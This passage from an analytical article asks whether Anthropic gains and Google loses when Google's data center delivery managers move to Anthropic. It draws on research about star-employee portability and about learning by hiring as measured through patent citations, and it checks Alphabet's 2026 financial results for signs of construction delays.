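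Unlike analysts, who write their own reports, delivery managers also depend on outside builders, most of whom work for many clients. Groysberg and his coauthors counted contacts outside the company among the things people can take with them. Knowing which electrical contractor finishes on time is as useful at Anthropic as it was at Google, provided the contractor has crews to spare. This could make a delivery manager's performance more portable than an analyst's.

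Staff who move to Anthropic don't bring Google's importance as a customer with them. A contractor that hopes for ten more jobs from Google has a strong reason to respond quickly, even on a Sunday. Anthropic now has enough projects to offer some of the same incentive, though most contractors at its sites report to the landlord.

Groysberg and his coauthors also found that teams often suffered for years after a star arrived, because colleagues resented the newcomer's pay and resources. This matters less for Anthropic, which had hardly any data center team before these hires. It is more relevant that about 36 percent of the analysts quit their new firms within three years, and another 29 percent in the following two. A data center takes about two years to build, so a manager who stayed for three might finish only one. If the former Google staff move on as quickly, Anthropic will have to recruit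 again in the middle of its largest projects.

Groysberg and his coauthors warned against applying their results too widely, and nobody seems to have repeated the study with construction managers. That would be difficult because no magazine ranks construction managers, and a data center's opening date depends on the weather, the grid and the supply of transformers as much as on any one person.

### Does the knowledge spread?

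Anthropic could also gain if its recruits teach their colleagues what they know. Researchers call this learning by hiring and usually study it through patents, which list the earlier inventions they build on. If a company hires an engineer and its new patents then begin to cite those of the engineer's former employer, the engineer probably brought some knowledge from the old job.

*Learning-by-Hiring* (Song, Almeida and Wu, 2003) examined the patents of engineers who moved from American firms to foreign ones. It found that hiring was more likely to transfer knowledge when the new employer depended less on its own past technology, when the engineer's expertise was far from what the employer already knew, and when the engineer worked outside the employer's main field. Moves within a country and between countries transferred knowledge about equally well.

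*Mobility of Engineers and International Knowledge Transfer* (2003), a companion paper, used a small sample. The researchers matched names on semiconductor patents from 1975 to 1995 and found 78 people who seemed to have moved from the United States to South Korea or Taiwan. Removing false matches left 28 engineers, with 72 patents before the move and 82 after it. Their new patents drew on the work of their former American employers. Interviews in both countries also suggested that such people had played a significant part in helping local chipmakers catch up with foreign rivals.

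In theory, Anthropic is close to the ideal employer for learning by hiring. It has no old building designs to defend, and its main expertise is in AI models, while the recruits work on things like substations and chilled water. It therefore has a great deal to learn from each of them. Google would have learned much less from hiring the same person, because it already employs others who know similar things.

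But Singh and Agrawal argued in *Recruiting for Ideas* (2010) that earlier studies had exaggerated the effect of hiring on the spread of such knowledge, because companies tend to hire inventors whose work they are already using. To correct for this, they measured how citations to an inventor's patents changed after each move, and compared that with the change for similar patents by other inventors.

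The new employer's citations of a recruit's earlier patents still rose by about 202 percent, from 1.4 a year to about 4 for every 100 such patents. But Singh and Agrawal found that almost half of the increase came from recruits citing themselves, and only about a third came from people in the company other than the recruits and their collaborators. The recruits' share did not shrink much over the years, as it should have if colleagues had gradually absorbed the ideas.

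If the same is true of data center knowledge, much of what Anthropic has acquired will remain in the heads of a few people, and Anthropic would lose it when they left, just as Google did. It would also have to keep paying for it every year, since employees who know something nobody else knows can demand high salaries. Singh and Agrawal noted that in such cases the recruit may keep much of the benefit that the employer hoped for. The standard procedures that Anthropic wants its delivery managers to write could spread the knowledge more widely, if the managers find time to write them.

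All this research is based on inventions, and a data center manager may never file a patent. Patent records don't show whether someone knows how to test a backup generator or can tell when a contractor's schedule is too optimistic. Such knowledge might spread more easily than an invention, because people can pick it up by working on the same site, or less easily, because there is no document to read. The patent studies cannot show which is true.

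Google may also learn from the employees it loses. *Should Auld Acquaintance Be Forgot?*, a study of semiconductor companies, found that firms that lost employees became more likely to cite the patents of the firms that hired them. Former colleagues apparently stay in touch and exchange ideas. The companies in the study had much less to do with each other than Google and Anthropic, which already deal with each other over chips, cloud contracts and guaranteed leases. If Anthropic's builders learn that a simpler building or a new kind of transformer works well, Google may soon hear about it, as far as confidentiality allows.

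### Signs of an effect so far

No public report blames a late Google data center on the departures. The financial results are, if anything, evidence against such delays. Google Cloud's revenue grew by 103 percent in the year to the third quarter of 2026, to $30.7 billion, and its operating income more than tripled, according to IBTimes UK. Google could hardly have achieved this without opening a lot of new capacity.

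Some other possible signs of trouble at Google could have different causes. Alphabet's assets not yet in service rose by 85 percent in the first nine months of 2026. Late construction might be part of the reason, but Alphabet's capital spending more than doubled in a year, so the total would have grown even if every site were on time. Google also agreed to rent capacity from SpaceX, which strong demand can explain.

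A moderate loss would not be visible in Alphabet's accounts in any case. Suppose the departures left $2 billion of chips, about 1 percent of Alphabet's capital spending for 2026, idle for three months. At the five-year write-off used earlier, the chips would lose $100 million in value, or 0.08 percent of Alphabet's third-quarter revenue. The same loss would be about 0.6 percent of Anthropic's quarterly revenue. A delay of a given size would therefore cost Anthropic roughly seven times as much relative to its revenue, which helps explain why it might value one of these managers more highly than Google does.

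The difference between Google's loss and Anthropic's gain is greatest in Wilson's new region. Anthropic's team there is so new that Wilson fills a gap, while Google lost one of many managers.

Little evidence yet shows what Anthropic has gained. Its first dedicated site began running in 2026, but no report describes it as ahead of or behind schedule. The former Google staff can take little credit or blame for it, because construction probably began before most of them arrived.

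The same delay applies to Google. Rogers, Wilson and their colleagues helped plan or build the sites it opened in late 2026. If their absence hurts Google, the effects should show in sites that open in 2027 and 2028. Johnston will have had a year or two to settle in by then. River Bend will be an early test for Anthropic, because Leung and Rogers were already at the company when work on the site began. Even if it opens on time in 2027, Hut 8 and its contractors will have done most of the work.
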